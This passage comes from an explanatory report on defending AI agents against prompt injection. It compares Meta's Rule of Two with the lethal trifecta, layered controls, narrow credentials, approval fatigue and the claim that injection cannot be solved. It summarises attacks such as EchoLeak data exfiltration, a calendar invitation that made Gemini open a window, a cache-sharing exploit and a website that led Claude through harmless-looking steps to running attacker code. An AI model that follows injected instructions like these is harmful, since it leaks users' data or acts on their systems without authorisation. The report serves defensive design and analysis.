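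Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it changes something or communicates externally (Conffab's 2025 repost). Meta's example of an agent with all three is an email assistant that reads messages from strangers, has access to the user's whole inbox and sends replies. Unlike the trifecta, the rule covers actions that send no data anywhere.

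| | EchoLeak | Gemini opens a window |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | A stranger's email | The title of an invitation |
| Private data or sensitive system | Company files | Household controls, if they count as sensitive |
| Outside communication or change | An image address that contains data | The window opens |
| Did the attack need the whole trifecta? | Yes | No, because no data left |
| Did the attack use all three properties in Meta's rule? | Yes | Only if household controls count as sensitive |

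Both rules describe EchoLeak correctly, but someone applying them beforehand could easily have missed the third part, a way to send data out, because Copilot only wrote answers for an employee and the employee's browser sent the data. One of the later ReLeak attacks used an environment that was supposed to have no outbound access. A company that relies on blocking outbound data therefore has to know every route the data could take.

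Removing one part of the trifecta wouldn't necessarily have stopped the window attack. Gemini had all three parts because it could read strangers' invitations, read private email and send data out. Google could have removed the third by blocking outside communication, but the window would still have opened. Meta's rule works better here if the company applying it classes household controls as sensitive. If it doesn't, the rule permits an agent that reads strangers' invitations and operates windows.

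It can be hard to tell what an agent has access to. In the Cline case, the agent that sorted issues had no publishing credentials, but it shared a cache with a workflow that did. Limiting the rule to one session also leaves a gap. An agent could read a web page on Monday and save a false memory from it, then use private data and send email on Tuesday without reading anything new from outside. To close the gap, the company would have to treat the saved memory as untrustworthy input too, along with messages from any other agent that has read a stranger's text.

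Either rule would limit what Meta's email assistant can do. It can't summarise the inbox if it can't read strangers' messages, it lacks context if it can't access the inbox, and it can only draft replies if it isn't allowed to send them. The last restriction is probably the least limiting, since the user can check a draft and send it.

### Controls along the whole path

Some designs place a check at each stage of an agent's operation instead of relying on one. *AgentWard* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) divides that operation into initialization, input processing, memory, decision-making and execution. Each stage has a different kind of control, and the controls coordinate with each other. A malicious skill carrying AgentWorm could meet one check when the agent loads it, another when it tries to add rules to the agent's files, and a third before its payload runs. Memory checks and sandboxes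 fit into such a design.

The researchers built AgentWard as a plug-in for OpenClaw and present it as a demonstration that the design is practical. The prototype is therefore stronger evidence that the controls can work together on a real agent than that they can stop a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters as well as single ones, so mixing filters with other kinds of control should help.

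Limited credentials reduce the damage when every check on the text has failed. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions someone has authorised. OpenAI advises companies to verify whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within set bounds. At ServiceNow, the agent that sorted tickets had all the rights of the administrator who started it. A credential that could only read and categorise the ticket would have prevented the leak, even though the agent accepted the attacker's text. The drawback is that the company has to set up many narrow credentials instead of one broad one, and some legitimate tasks will fail because somebody forgot a permission. Narrow credentials also don't prevent misuse of a permission that the task needs, such as paying the right invoice into the wrong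 account.

### Human approval and fatigue

A person who has to approve an action can notice what the agent missed. For example, a Gemini user who says "thanks" and then sees a request to open the window can tell that the request is out of place. Approval works best when requests are rare and show the important detail. The owner of the joinery firm can check a request that says "Pay €8,400 to an account we have never used", but has nothing to check in one that says only "Allow this command?"

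Frequent approval requests tire people. If one request in 10,000 were malicious, someone who approved 50 a day would see one about every 200 days, and by then would probably not be reading carefully. Others get rid of the requests altogether, like the OpenClaw user who went back to an older version.

Anthropic defends its coding agent, Claude Code, with Auto Mode, which replaces many approval requests with an automatic safety check and has been the default since mid-August 2026. An outside firm working for Anthropic ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00 per cent. In *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Heaton (2026) contrasts this result with a targeted attack by Rehberger that succeeded roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time in a small sample. Rehberger set up a website that led Claude through a series of reasonable steps to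 running his code, without telling it to do anything harmful.

Both results can be right, because Rehberger was looking for one attack that worked, while the firm was measuring an average over many scenarios. His sample is also too small to give a precise rate. But a check that looks only for suspicious instructions would have missed his attack, which contained none. A person asked to approve each step might not have noticed anything wrong either.

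### Whether prompt injection can be solved

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that anyone will eliminate prompt injection. The centre contrasts it with SQL injection, the equivalent attack on databases, which programmers can prevent because a database can keep commands and data apart (David C, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*). It therefore advises concentrating on reducing the impact of injections, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports that the centre wants developers to treat models as "confusable deputies" and limit what a compromised one can do.

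OpenAI took a similar view in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), a post about its browser agent. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI sells the agent, so it had little to gain from exaggerating the problem, though the statement also lowers what customers can expect of the product.

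The claims for CaMeL and FIDES don't contradict the NCSC or OpenAI, because those claims concern the system around the model. Both designs use ordinary code to keep a misled model from taking certain actions, so the model doesn't have to recognise an injection. This is close to what the NCSC recommends. Newer models have made successful injections much rarer, but a rate of 2 per cent within 15 attempts is still not zero, so these results don't contradict the NCSC or OpenAI either.

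How much useful work an agent can do under such guarantees is still disputed. A fixed plan works well for tasks with predictable steps, such as sending a quotation. For open-ended work, such as dealing with the landlord's letter, a company has to choose between a less capable agent, an agent that asks staff more questions, and some remaining risk.

These guarantees alone would not have protected the joinery firm, because CaMeL would carry out a plan to pay the account named on the invoice. It would stop the payment only if someone had written a rule requiring account numbers to come from the firm's own supplier records and the attacker had not already changed those records.
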